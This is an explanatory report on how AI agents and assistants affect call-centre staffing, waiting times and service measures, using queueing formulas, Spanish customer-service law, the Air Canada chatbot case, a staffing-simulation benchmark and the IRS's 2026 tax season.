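A general preference also doesn't account for how long customers often have to wait to get what they prefer. Suppose that trying the software takes *t* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*, and that reaching a person and talking to them takes *W* minutes. Trying the software first then takes *t* + (1 − *p*)*W* minutes on average, because some customers need the person anyway. This is quicker than going straight to the person when *t* is less than *pW*.

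Suppose a chat with an AI agent lasts four minutes and works half the time, which is within the range estimated for T-Tech's agent. If a representative can answer at once and needs six minutes, *pW* is three minutes, which is less than the length of the chat, so the customer is better off asking for the representative. If there is a ten-minute queue, *W* is 16 minutes and *pW* is eight, so the AI agent is the better choice. A customer who told Gartner that they prefer people could therefore still choose the AI agent when the queue is long.

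This calculation leaves out some things that matter to customers. Explaining a problem twice is annoying, and some people would wait several extra minutes to avoid it. A wrong answer that sounds right does more harm than an obvious failure, because the customer stops looking for help. A company can also change the result by letting customers keep their place in the queue while they try the software, so that a failed attempt adds almost no time.

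The trials at Alibaba and T-Tech did not offer this choice. T-Tech's customers could ask for a person, but did so in only about 12% of conversations, far below the 64% in Gartner's poll. That doesn't settle the question, because some of the others may have given up, and people who contact a bank's chat service have already decided not to phone. In a better test, researchers would tell callers how long the queue was, offer a random half of them an AI agent, and follow both groups until the problem was solved or abandoned.

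### What the quality figures leave out

Customers rated 17% of the chats in Alibaba's August 2024 trial, giving an average of 3.57 out of five. If every unrated chat had received a one, the average for all chats would be 1.4, and if every one had received a five, it would be 4.8. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much any overall average depends on assuming that customers who left no rating were about as satisfied as those who did.

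Random assignment does not remove this problem, because the software may change who answers the survey. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 customers are content and would give 4.5, while 200 are unhappy and would give 1.5. The true average is 3.9, and a survey would match it if 15% of each group replied. If 30% of the unhappy customers replied instead, the survey average would drop to 3.5 without any change in opinion. That gap is about as large as the one between the ratings of Alibaba's AI agent and its workers. The agent may well have been less pleasant to deal with, but part of the difference could have come from irritated customers being more likely to reply.

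Customers who give up are often missing from service-quality figures. They have no resolution to rate, and some measures leave them out of the total. The US tax agency's "level of service", for example, excludes callers who hang up before they join a queue. A centre's figures can therefore improve when the customers it serves worst give up.

Waiting times can also mislead because many centres start the clock only when a caller joins the queue for a representative. Suppose a company's callers used to hold for five minutes. The company installs a voice agent that talks to them for four minutes before passing them on, and the queue shortens to two minutes. The company reports that the average wait has fallen by more than half, but a caller who needs a person now reaches one after six minutes instead of five. The company would see this increase only if it measured from the first ring until someone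 able to help picked up.

Independent surveys avoid some of these faults, because the company does not choose whom to ask and a customer who hung up can still take part. But they provide less detail. Someone who rates an energy supplier three months after a chat may not remember, or may never have known, whether they dealt with software.

### Legal rights to a person and to a prompt answer

Spain has written some of these points into law. The official text, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), covers suppliers of water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026)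 confirmed in November that companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

Under the law, a company may not use automatic answering as its only form of service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point, and that person must reply in real time and give some identification. Companies must meet 95% of these requests within three minutes "on average". They may not cut off a customer because the wait is too long. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor.

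A separate rule requires companies to answer 95% of phone calls within three minutes. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a representative, so a recorded message doesn't qualify, but a voice agent that listens and offers a transfer apparently does. The wait for a person is timed separately, starting when the caller asks for one. Time spent with the voice agent before that request still doesn't count as waiting, though the customer can decide when to make the request.

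The law leaves companies some room in busy seasons, because they must evaluate their service once a year and the text does not set a separate target for each month. Suppose a shop receives 80% of its calls in ordinary months and answers 99% of those in time, but answers only 79% in time during its Christmas peak. Its figure for the year is 95%, which appears to satisfy the rule.

Companies must publish their evaluations, have an accredited auditor check them, with an error of no more than 5% in each measure, and prove that they complied. Another provision bans satisfaction surveys before the company has resolved the customer's problem. This should stop firms from collecting good marks for polite conversations that didn't solve the problem, but it does not make more people reply.

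Banks are exempt from much of this because sector rules take priority in finance. The amended law only requires financial firms to answer calls as soon as their staff and equipment allow, and its provisions on published evaluations and audits do not apply to them. For other companies, the first evaluations to cover a full year under the new rules will be for 2027, so the law's effect on waiting times is still unknown. In the United States, the Senate bill on call centres would also give customers a right to speak to a person, but without Spain's three-minute limit.

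Rules on access to a person do not help customers who have no reason to ask for one because the software's answer sounds right. For example, in 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the claim. It later argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

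The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no duty to check one against the other. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum is small for an airline. On most measures of service, the chat would have looked like a success, since Moffatt got an instant answer, did not need a representative and bought the tickets.

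## How saved minutes turn into fewer staff, or do not

An AI assistant saves staff a little time on each contact, and an AI agent handles some contacts without them. An employer can turn either saving into fewer jobs only if the time saved adds up to the work of whole people during the hours when customers call. Planners calculate this with a method that predates computers, and the same method shows how easily a saving can disappear.

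### From minutes to people

The offered load, *R*, is the amount of work that arrives, measured as the number of people it would keep busy. It equals the number of calls an hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. If a centre receives 600 calls an hour and each takes six minutes to handle, that is 3,600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 60 people busy, so *R* = 60.

Sixty people could not run this centre, because calls arrive in clumps. A team with exactly enough people for the work loses time whenever the phones go quiet and can never win it back, so its queue keeps growing. Most centres work out how many extra people they need with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish mathematician who developed it. As Gans and colleagues explain, it assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times follow a pattern with many short calls and a few very long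 ones, and that staff take callers in order. It also assumes that every caller waits until somebody answers. With *N* people on duty, the chance that a caller has to wait is then

*C* = *A* / (*S* + *A*)

where *A* is (*R*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *R*), and *S* is the sum of *R*ᵐ / *m*! for every whole number *m* from 0 to *N* − 1. The average wait is *C* × *h* / (*N* − *R*), where *h* is the handling time. The last part matters most in practice. As *N* gets close to *R*, the division is by a smaller and smaller number, so waits grow very steeply as the slack runs out.

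A simpler rule comes close to the same answer:

*N* = *R* + *β*√*R*

A centre needs enough people for its load, *R*, plus a cushion proportional to the square root of *R*. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008), which used a US bank's call records, calls this cushion the "safety staffing" above the minimum. The square root arises because, if nobody ever had to wait, the number of callers being served at any moment would vary randomly around *R* with a standard deviation of √*R*, so the cushion covers a typical surge. The Copenhagen Telephone Company was using rules of this kind in 1913, and Gans and colleagues report that in tests the rule rarely missed the best staffing level by more than one person.

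The number *β* reflects how much the company cares about waiting. Gans and colleagues give a formula for the cheapest *β*, based on the cost of an hour of a customer's waiting relative to an hour of a representative's time. By that formula, the cheapest *β* is 1 if the company values the customer's hour at about 1.3 times the representative's, and 1.68 if it values it at ten times.

The cushion grows more slowly than the load, so large centres need proportionally fewer extra staff. With *β* = 1, a centre with a load of 60 needs 8 extra people, or 13%, while one with a load of 600 needs 25, or 4%.

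### A worked example

With *β* = 1, the centre that takes 600 six-minute calls an hour needs 60 + √60 = 67.7 people, so it puts 68 on duty.

Now suppose the centre buys an assistant that lets each representative handle 15% more contacts an hour, the average gain at the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Handling time falls by 13%, from 6 minutes to about 5.2 (6 / 1.15). The load drops to 52.2 and the rule gives 59.4, so the centre needs 60 people.

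Suppose instead that it installs an AI agent that finishes 20% of the calls, and that the other 480 take 10% longer because customers arrive annoyed or have to repeat themselves. The load is 480 × 6.6 minutes, or 52.8 people. The rule gives 60.07, which rounds up to 61, although 60 would be almost enough.

| | Load (*R*) | Staff on duty (*N*) | Callers who wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
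| Before | 60 | 68 | 23% | 10 seconds |
| AI assistant | 52.2 | 60 | 21% | 8 seconds |
| AI agent | 52.8 | 61 | 19.5% | 9 seconds |

The percentages and waits come from the full Erlang C formula. They differ a little between rows mainly because a centre cannot employ a fraction of a person. In each case about 85% of callers get an answer within 20 seconds, which meets the common target of 80%.

The two products reduce staffing by similar amounts. A 15% gain in output cuts the staff on duty by 12%, and automating 20% of calls cuts it by 10%. A small gain may not reduce staffing at all. If handling time fell by 1.1%, the amount by which Alibaba's assistant shortened chats, the rule would give 67.04, so the centre would still need 68 people. With the same reduction, a centre with ten times the load could cut about seven people.

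The number of people a centre employs can fall by more than the number on the phones. If it employs two people for each one on the phones, as in Gans and colleagues' example, eight fewer on the phones would mean 16 fewer jobs.

### Harder calls for those who remain

In the example, the AI agent's calls were of average length, but software usually takes the short ones first. If the 120 calls it finishes would have taken three minutes each, finishing them removes only 360 minutes of work. The load falls to 54 and the centre needs 62 people. If the remaining calls also take 10% longer, the load rises to 59.4 and the centre needs 68 people, as many as before it used the AI agent. The company could still truthfully report that AI handles a fifth of its calls.

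Suppose a software agent finishes a share *a* of calls and makes the rest longer by a share *x*. If the calls it finishes are of average length, the staff's workload changes by a factor of (1 − *a*)(1 + *x*). With *a* at 20%, the saving is gone once the remaining calls take 25% longer, or 90 extra seconds on a six-minute call. With *a* at 50%, the remaining calls would have to take twice as long. Bad handovers could therefore cancel the saving more easily with the weak agents of a few years ago than with better ones. At Alibaba in 2024, chats that the agent passed on because it could not handle the request lasted about a fifth longer than chats a person had handled from the start.

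### Customers who come back

A contact that fails to solve the customer's problem leads to another contact. If a share *r* of contacts leads to a repeat, 100 new problems produce 100 first contacts, 100*r* second ones, 100*r*² third ones and so on, for a total of 100 / (1 − *r*). At a repeat rate of 38%, which Ni and colleagues recorded at Alibaba, every 100 problems produce about 161 contacts. At 40% they produce about 167, or 3.3% more. In the assistant example, that rise would increase the load from 52.2 to 53.9 and the staff needed from 60 to 62, cancelling a quarter of the saving. A repeat rate of about 46% would cancel all of it.

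The calculation assumes that returning customers need as much staff time as new ones and are as likely to return again. Neither is certain, and people with stubborn problems may need more time and be more likely to return.

Alibaba's trials suggest that the danger is modest so far. Its assistant made no measurable difference to the rate. On chats eligible for its AI agent, the rate rose by a statistically uncertain 2.3 points, which adds 0.13 points across all chats. If the agent had handled every chat with the same rise, the load would have grown by about 4%.

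Errors that have to be fixed later also make task times less predictable, which can lengthen waits. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that works through tasks one at a time. By hand, a task takes an hour on average and seldom much more or less. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of tasks a mistake slips through and takes another 2.3 hours on average to fix. The average task time falls to 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%. Yet by their formula, if work by hand would keep the team busy half the time, AI raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42, because occasional long repairs delay the tasks behind them. If work by hand would keep the team busy 90% of the time, AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to about three. AI shortens the average wait only when work by hand would keep the team busy more than 76% of the time.

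This is a mathematical model with invented numbers, and it exaggerates the effect for a large call centre, where a long repair occupies one person out of dozens. The effect is more relevant to a small team of specialists who take the hardest cases. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a sensible reviewer under pressure will check fewer drafts, since each minute of checking delays everyone in the queue. More mistakes would then get through when the team is busiest and has the least time to repair them.

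Customers who hang up may call again, and Erlang C leaves out these repeat calls. A common refinement called Erlang A allows for callers hanging up but assumes that they never call back. A shop's customers might not, but people applying for food benefits in Missouri have to complete an interview, usually by phone, and cannot apply elsewhere. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the state's call centres using records from *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit in which a federal judge ruled that the congested phone system had denied applicants due process.

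At one centre, 52 staff faced about 2,930 calls a day, and callers who got through had waited almost two hours on average. Daw and colleagues estimate that only about 620 of those calls were new requests and that most of the rest were people redialling. Under their model, which accounts for redialling, the centre would need 194 staff to bring the average wait under a minute. Under Erlang A, which does not, it would need only 125. At another centre, where waits were under two minutes, both models gave 58. The records did not show who was redialling, so the exact figures depend on assumptions about caller behaviour. It is easier to trust the finding that the models differ at the first centre and agree at the second, because redialling adds little work where few callers hang up.

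In this model, a 10% gain in speed has the same effect on waits as a 10% rise in staff. The agency had estimated that it needed at least 150 more people to get waits below two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that, for the centre with 52 staff, handling time would have to fall by 75% with no new people, or by 50% with 50 more. Both options provide similar capacity, since 52 people working four times as fast can handle as many calls as 208 at the old speed, and 102 working twice as fast can handle as many as 204. No trial of an AI assistant has cut handling time by close to 50%.

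### Cheaper service and extra contacts

Torsten Slok's case for lasting employment depends on customers making more contacts when service becomes cheaper or easier. Earlier self-service offers some evidence that they do. *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, a field study at a large US health insurer, pointed out that a website can replace some phone calls but also shows customers a great deal of information about their policies and claims, which can prompt new questions. Call Centre Helper's *Does Self-Service Really Reduce Call Volumes?* quotes research from the Warrington College of Business that found web self-service increased phone calls by 14%.

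A rise of that size would cancel the saving in the assistant example, taking the load from 52.2 back to 59.5, and the centre would need 68 people. But when a website raises a question it cannot answer, the customer has to ring. An AI agent can often answer the follow-up question, so the 14% is a better guide to the effect of a bad help page than to that of a good agent.

Overloaded centres also face extra demand from people who have stopped trying to get through and will call again once they hear that calls are being answered. A manager who forecasts from past call records will not anticipate these calls.

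### Cover, chats and supervision

A centre needs somebody on duty whenever it is open, however little work there is. If two people's worth of calls arrive each hour at night, the square-root rule gives 3.4 people, so four are on duty. An assistant that cuts the load by 13% lowers that to 3.1, which still means four people. Staffing one seat round the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A company with many small night teams can therefore buy a lot of software without cutting any shifts.

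Shift lengths also limit how far saved minutes reduce staffing. In an example from Gans and colleagues, every shift lasts nine hours, with seven on the phones. If software removes work only between eleven and two, the company may still need the same people to cover the early morning and late afternoon. In that case, it saves labour only if it can find people willing to work shorter or split shifts.

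Splitting a team also increases the number of staff needed, because each smaller team must have its own spare capacity. One team with a load of 60 needs 68 people, while two teams with a load of 30 each need 36 apiece, or 72 in all. A company that creates a separate group for the difficult cases that AI passes on therefore needs more staff, unless the specialists work enough faster to make up the difference.

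Planners can easily miscalculate the load from chat. The average chat in the trial that Wang and colleagues analysed lasted 462 seconds, but the worker spent only 248 of them in that customer's window. At 600 such chats an hour, the load is 77 workers if measured by chat length and 41 if measured by active time. Dividing 77 by 3.14, the average number of chats a worker had open when a new one began, gives 25. The true figure depends on how many chats a person can handle at once before replies slow down, which a company has to find out by trying. Until then, it cannot tell how many staff a 10% cut in chat length would save. If the cut comes out of the time the customer spends typing, it may save none.

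Staff also have to supervise the software, as workers did with the AI agent at Alibaba. In the worked example, if each of the 120 calls an hour that the agent finishes needs one minute of supervision, that adds enough work for two people, and the centre needs 63 staff instead of 61. Wang and colleagues discuss whether supervision should be a separate job. Specialists might notice an unhappy customer sooner, but they would lose touch with ordinary cases and spend their days with customers the software had already failed to help. Having the same workers supervise the agent and handle their own chats avoids that and keeps the team in one pool, but a worker busy with other chats may step in late.

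Alibaba paid workers the same for a chat on their list whether they or the AI had handled it, so a chat the AI finished took less of a worker's time but cost the company just as much in piece-rate pay. To save money as well as time, Alibaba would have had to change the rate.

### Fewer people, shorter waits or longer conversations

Where a real saving remains, the employer must choose how to use it. The centre with the assistant can go down to 60 people and serve customers much as before. It can keep 68 people and let them spend 47 more seconds on each call, which restores the old six minutes and might prevent some repeat contacts. Or it can keep 68 people and answer faster, which cuts the share of callers who wait from 23% to about 2%.

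That last choice helps customers very little here, since they were waiting only ten seconds to begin with, but it helps a great deal at a centre that was short of staff. The table shows Erlang C results for the same 600 calls an hour with three team sizes, each kept the same when the assistant arrives.

| Staff on duty | Average wait before the assistant | Average wait with it |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 10 seconds | under 1 second |
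| 64 | 46 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 61 | about 5 minutes | 6 seconds |

In reality, many callers would hang up during a five-minute wait and some would ring again, so the understaffed centre's recorded figures would be different. Part of the improvement would be fewer lost calls. Daw and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of Missouri, where waits fell sharply with each extra person when staffing was low and more slowly after that.

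A badly overloaded team may need a lot of automation before customers notice anything. Bartolucci and Vivo give the minimum share of tasks that must go through the AI before the queue stops growing. If work arrives 10% faster than the team can clear it by hand, and the AI saves 15% of staff time per task after checks and repairs, that share is 61%. If checks and repairs take up all the time the AI saves, sending more tasks through it won't help, however quickly it writes drafts.

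These sums suggest that a company already answering within seconds will cut jobs, because it gains almost nothing from answering sooner. A benefits office or tax authority with long queues can instead keep its staff and use the software to serve people who now give up waiting. But a finance minister may, for budget reasons, cut staff even at an office with a two-hour queue, and the software then only keeps the queue from getting longer.

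In the mathematical model from *Customer Service Operations*, adding a chatbot raises profit from 1.70 to 2.40, in the model's units, even if the company keeps the same staff and the same rules for transferring customers between workers. Also adjusting the staffing raises profit to 2.76, adjusting the transfer rules instead raises it to 2.70, and adjusting both raises it to 2.82. So more than 60% of the total gain comes from the chatbot alone, and either change brings most of the rest.

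### Rehearsing the change in a simulator

These effects all act at once, so the result is hard to predict. *RehearsalBench*, which Siddiqui and Perera published in November 2026, tests whether AI systems can predict it. Their simulator creates callers one by one, each with a type of request, a handling time and a limit to their patience. Callers hang up if they wait longer than that limit, and may ring again. The patterns come from the call records of two banks between 1999 and 2003.

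The records include no use of AI, so Siddiqui and Perera had to assume its effects. They assumed that an assistant shortens handling time by 0% to 13%, a range based on Brynjolfsson and colleagues' work, and that a voice agent resolves 14% to 36% of calls and lengthens the rest by up to 90 seconds. The simulator draws the exact values for each bank and hides them from the AI system under test.

Ten models from six developers each acted as manager of 14 fictional banks, twice. In the first part of the test, they read 26 weeks of management reports and chose a plan, which could include more staff, different hours, callbacks, training or AI. In the second part, they all forecast the effects of the same list of changes. The simulator then ran every plan on the same sequences of calls, which a real centre cannot do.

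On average, every model predicted the direction of each effect correctly, including the less obvious ones. For instance, the models predicted that a voice agent would make the calls left to staff longer, although each bank's papers included a note from the seller promising that those calls would be 30% shorter. Their predictions of the size of each effect were less accurate. They predicted that an assistant would save 9.0 to 12.6 seconds a call, compared with 8.6 in the simulator, and that callbacks would cut waiting by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, compared with 0.2. They also predicted that a voice agent would raise repeat contacts by about half a percentage point, compared with a simulated rise of 0.1 points.

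The fivefold error has a small effect on staffing. Raising a repeat rate of 38% by half a point adds 0.8% to the load, or half a person in a centre with a load of 60. The simulator's number is also an assumption, so the models may have been closer to the truth about real voice agents than their scores suggest. A more serious weakness is that the simulated voice agent is as likely to resolve a long call as a short one. As the worked example showed, this leaves out one of the main reasons automated calls save less labour than expected.

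Siddiqui and Perera also gave the models 33 real changes to forecast, about a third of them in contact centres, after disguising the organisations and checking that the models had not memorised the results. Models that forecast well in the simulator tended to forecast well here, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 12 models, where 1 would mean an identical order. This supports using the benchmark to choose between models, though part of the agreement may come from how well each model estimates its own uncertainty. The comparison does not test whether a plan that works in the simulator would work in a real centre.

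The plans relied mostly on people. Seven of the nine models that finished enough runs to be ranked found plans worth 5% to 7% of the total cost of changing nothing, and nearly all of those plans moved staff around. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, never chose a voice agent. One bank's finance department wanted to cut payroll by 10%. Astra found that almost 16,000 weekday calls between 9 p.m. and midnight had reached a recording because nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks, did not commit to the payroll cut, and left the bank about $157,000 better off over 13 weeks.

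## What automation does to seasonal staffing

In theory, an AI agent can halve the number of temporary staff a contact centre hires for its busy season, if it performs as well at the peak as planned. No published controlled study appears to have tested whether this happens. The fullest records of a real peak come from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It hired fewer than half as many new staff for the 2026 tax season as for 2025, and sent more callers to its voicebots. The voicebots did only a small part of the work that staff stopped doing, and callers waited longer.

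### A peak of two and a half times normal

The centre in the earlier worked example takes 600 six-minute calls an hour and needs 68 people on duty. If its calls rise to 1,500 an hour before Christmas, the load rises from 60 to 150. By the square-root rule the centre then needs 163 people, so it has to find 95 temporary staff.

Now suppose the centre has an AI agent that finishes 20% of calls and makes the rest 10% longer. In an ordinary week it needs 61 people. At the peak, staff handle 1,200 calls of 6.6 minutes each, a load of 132, and the centre needs 144 people. It hires 83 temporary staff instead of 95, so automating a fifth of the calls removes only an eighth of the temporary jobs.

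Seasonal calls may be easier to automate than ordinary ones, since many callers in December want to know where a parcel is. If the software finishes 40% of calls at the peak, the load falls to 99 and the centre needs 109 people, 48 of them temporary.

| | Staff in an ordinary week | Staff at the peak | Temporary staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 68 | 163 | 95 |
| AI agent finishes 20% of calls all year | 61 | 144 | 83 |
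| AI agent finishes 20%, rising to 40% at the peak | 61 | 109 | 48 |

The company could also keep its 68 regular staff and make all the cuts in temporary hiring, which would leave 41 temporary jobs in the last case. Many employers would find that easier, because hiring fewer people in October doesn't upset current staff. To manage the peak with no temporary staff, the company would need software that finished about 64% of calls.

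The smaller team has little protection if the software fails. The 1,500 calls an hour then require 150 hours of work, but the 109 people can answer only 1,090 of them, so the queue grows by 410 callers an hour. A one-hour outage leaves 41 hours of work waiting. Once the software is back, the centre has only ten people to spare, so the queue takes about four hours to clear, even if nobody calls twice.

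A modest shortfall can do similar damage without an outage. If the software finishes 34% of calls instead of 40%, the load reaches 109, the same as the number of people on duty, and the queue keeps growing. Like a centre without an AI agent, this one has to forecast how many people will call and how long each call will take, but it also has to forecast what share of seasonal questions its software will finish. It needs that forecast two or three months ahead because recruiting and training take that long.

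A cautious planner might therefore staff for a success rate of 30% while hoping for 40%. That takes 66 temporary staff, 29 fewer than with no AI agent. The reduction should be smaller in the first season with new software than in later ones, since the company has no record yet of how the software performs during a peak.

### The American tax season with fewer staff

Three official bodies examined the IRS's 2026 season: GAO; the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the agency; and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers in difficulty.

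According to GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026), the IRS unit that answers phones and letters ended the season with 16% fewer staff than a year before. Most of the nearly 5,900 people who left it in the previous fiscal year had accepted deferred resignation or early retirement. Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* reports that the whole division that serves taxpayers shrank by 21% during 2025, from 42,122 people to 33,264.

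The Treasury also approved seasonal hiring for the IRS's phone and letter unit four months later than usual, and by late March the unit had filled 2,239 of 3,500 approved posts. Only 524 of the recruits were fully trained for both phones and letters when the busiest weeks began in mid-February. The IRS borrowed another 977 people from departments such as information technology to work on letters, but none finished training before the season ended.

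| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the phone and letter unit at the end | 23,174 | 19,437 |
| New staff hired for the season | 4,824 | 2,239 by late March |
| Calls received | 27.9 million | 24.7 million |
| Calls answered by staff | 8.9 million | 6.9 million |
| Calls answered by automation | 4.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Average wait for a person | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Official service measure | 87% (goal 85%) | 73% (goal 70%) |
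| Unanswered letters and forms at the end | 7.6 million | 6.8 million |

Staff answered two million fewer calls, and automation answered 300,000 more, making up for about 15% of the drop. Because fewer people called, the share of calls that reached a person or got a completed automated answer fell only from 48% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

The IRS saved far more staff time by accepting longer queues. Its managers cut the service goal from 85% to 70%, which under the square-root rule means keeping fewer spare staff. Officials told GAO that they wanted to balance calls against letters, while TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) describes the lower goal as a response to the staff shortage. Both explanations can be true, because the same staff handle calls and letters.

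Staff spent almost 333,000 hours waiting for the phone to ring, down from over a million the year before, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026). GAO's count for 2025 was slightly lower, at over 950,000 hours, and its figures imply that staff spent about 23 minutes of phone time on each call they answered that year, excluding idle time. If that rate held in 2026, answering two million fewer calls freed about 760,000 hours, and shorter idle time freed about 620,000 more. Staff would have needed about 114,000 hours to answer the 300,000 extra automated calls at the same rate, and probably less, because voicebots complete the simpler requests.

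Staff used some of the freed time to answer letters. They reduced the backlog of unanswered correspondence by 11%, although 7 million new items arrived, up from 6.4 million the year before. At the 2023 rate of 1.21 cases closed an hour, the 620,000 hours of avoided idle time would be enough for about 750,000 cases. The IRS could not use all of those hours this way because it also had 3,700 fewer people.

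### What the voicebots did

GAO reports that automation handled 41% of the calls the IRS answered in 2026, up from 34%. The share rose mostly because staff answered fewer calls, and better software contributed little. If staff had answered 8.9 million calls again, the same 4.8 million automated answers would have made up 35% of the total.

Nearly all the automated answers came from voicebots, which can tell callers the status of a return or book an appointment at a local office. Across all IRS phone lines, voicebots took 27.6 million calls and completed 17% of them, the Taxpayer Advocate Service found. About 46% of callers transferred to a person and 14% were cut off or hung up. The 17% completion rate, achieved during a peak, is close to the 20% in the worked example and far below the 40% that would halve temporary hiring.

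Callers who most needed to speak to a person got the worst service. Staff answered 31% of the 3.4 million calls to the line for people arranging to pay tax they owe, after an average wait of 45 minutes. They answered 19% of calls to the line for people whose refunds the IRS had stopped on suspicion of identity theft. But they answered 78% of calls to the line for questions about tax law, after a wait of about four minutes.

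The IRS did better where it removed the reason to call. Its filters hold back returns that look like identity theft until the taxpayer proves who they are, often by phone. In the 2026 season it released 269,000 of these refunds by checking its own records, without contacting the taxpayer, up from 24,000 the year before. Those taxpayers had one less reason to call, but the voicebot figures don't include them.

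The agency also created calls by sending about four million notices to taxpayers who had given no usable bank details for a refund, as part of a move away from paper cheques. The notices did not give the phone number for requesting a cheque, and some went to people who had expected to owe tax. By late March, 352,000 calls had reached a recorded line set up to explain the change.

### A service measure that leaves out most calls

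The 73% in the table, like the 87% for 2025, covers only callers who joined a queue for a person, so it leaves out those who hang up in the phone menu or while talking to a voicebot. The IRS also counts a few recorded messages as answered calls.

A score of 73% with 6.9 million answered calls means that only about 9.6 million of the 24.7 million calls received were counted. In January 2026, the IRS renamed the measure from "level of service" to "assistor service rate" and added live chats to it. This barely changed the score, which is 72.6% under the new formula and would have been 72.5% under the old one.

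The measure also covers only about 30 of the agency's roughly 100 phone lines, the ones run by the phone and letter unit. TIGTA found that the 88% score and three-minute wait published for 2024 likewise came from 33 lines (CPA Practice Advisor, 2025). The average wait in 2026 was 27 minutes on the lines outside the measure, which include the one for people who owe tax.

| Measure for the 2026 season | Result |
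|---|---|
| Official rate, main lines | 73% |
| Calls to the main lines that staff answered, leaving out voicebot calls | 59% |
| The same for all other lines | 34% |
| Calls seeking help that got it from a person or a machine, to the end of February (TIGTA) | 44% |
| Calls to the main lines that staff answered, counting voicebot calls | 21% |

None of these figures is definitive. The 21% is too low because it leaves out callers who wanted only the status of a refund and got it from a voicebot. It is also based on 32.8 million calls to the main lines, well above GAO's count of 24.7 million, possibly because a call that a voicebot passes to a person can be counted twice. The 44% counts every automated answer as help, whether or not it solved the problem. TIGTA gave 30% for the same weeks of 2025, but the IRS left out some of its new voicebot calls that year, so the apparent improvement may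 not be real.

An answer rate that counts only callers who reach the queue can rise even when automation makes service worse. Suppose 100 callers want to speak to a person, staff answer 70, and 30 hang up in the queue, so the rate is 70%. The agency then puts a voicebot in front of the queue, and 15 of those 30 give up while talking to it. Staff still answer 70 callers, but the rate rises to 82% because only 85 callers reached the queue.

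The IRS had planned to introduce a broader measure by October 2026, combining calls, chats and letters into a single rate of enquiries dealt with. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that the new measure must also record whether the taxpayer's problem was solved. The agency surveys chatbot and voicebot users on whether the software helped, but people who were cut off seldom respond.

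### What auditors found in the chat service

The IRS's collection unit, which deals with people who owe tax or have not filed, has had a website chatbot since December 2021. It gives pre-written answers and uses no generative AI. In March 2025, TIGTA typed 53 keywords into the chatbot, and for 44 of them it either failed to recognise the keyword or gave a poor answer (*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026). It did not recognise "Debit Card", and some terms brought up lines of computer code. The chatbot's own menus worked much better, with weaknesses in 29 of 206 paths. The IRS says it has since corrected the broken links and inadequate answers.

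Customers can move from the chatbot to a live chat with a member of staff. The unit's records for 2023 and 2024 show that 54% of these chats ended without a resolution. In 40% of the unresolved chats, the customer left before anyone answered, which points to a shortage of staff at least as much as to bad advice. But the records are too unreliable to support exact figures, since they show one employee handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three.

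The IRS never checked whether its chat service reduced phone calls. An internal document credited the chatbot with a fall in phone demand, but TIGTA found no analysis to support the statement. The IRS also asked chatbot users two questions at the end of each session but did not collect or read the answers. The agency therefore has no evidence that the chatbot reduced its need for seasonal staff.

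Calls handled by people also go wrong. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings from February to May 2025 and judged that 52 fell short. The most common faults were long holds and calls that staff dropped, ended early or failed to transfer. In 14 calls, the taxpayer received wrong information. A new AI agent could match that standard without being perfect, but the IRS would have to assess its calls and those handled by staff in the same way to know whether it did.

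The agency did introduce a more modern tool during the 2026 season, an AI assistant called "Archie" that searches its procedures manual for staff. Archie was ready for the phone and letter unit by 16 February, just before a peak in calls. About 12,000 representatives had access by the summer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, but using it was optional and nobody has yet published an evaluation.

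### Why the tax season is a poor test of automation

Too much changed between 2025 and 2026 to isolate the effect of the voicebots. The IRS lost experienced staff, lowered its service goal, hired late after a government shutdown, implemented new tax deductions and stopped sending most paper cheques. All of these affect the number of calls or the number of people free to answer them. There was also no comparison group, since every taxpayer dealt with the same agency in the same weeks.

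The fall in calls illustrates the difficulty. IRS officials had expected more calls because of the new tax law, but the agency received 3.1 million fewer. The officials told GAO that better online tools and faster replies to letters may explain the fall. Visits to the agency's refund-tracking page rose by about 29 million, to 346 million. If one in ten of the extra visits replaced a call, that would account for almost the whole fall, and the page would have reduced the queue far more than the voicebots did. But people also check a refund more often when it is late, and some may have stopped calling because the agency was hard to reach.

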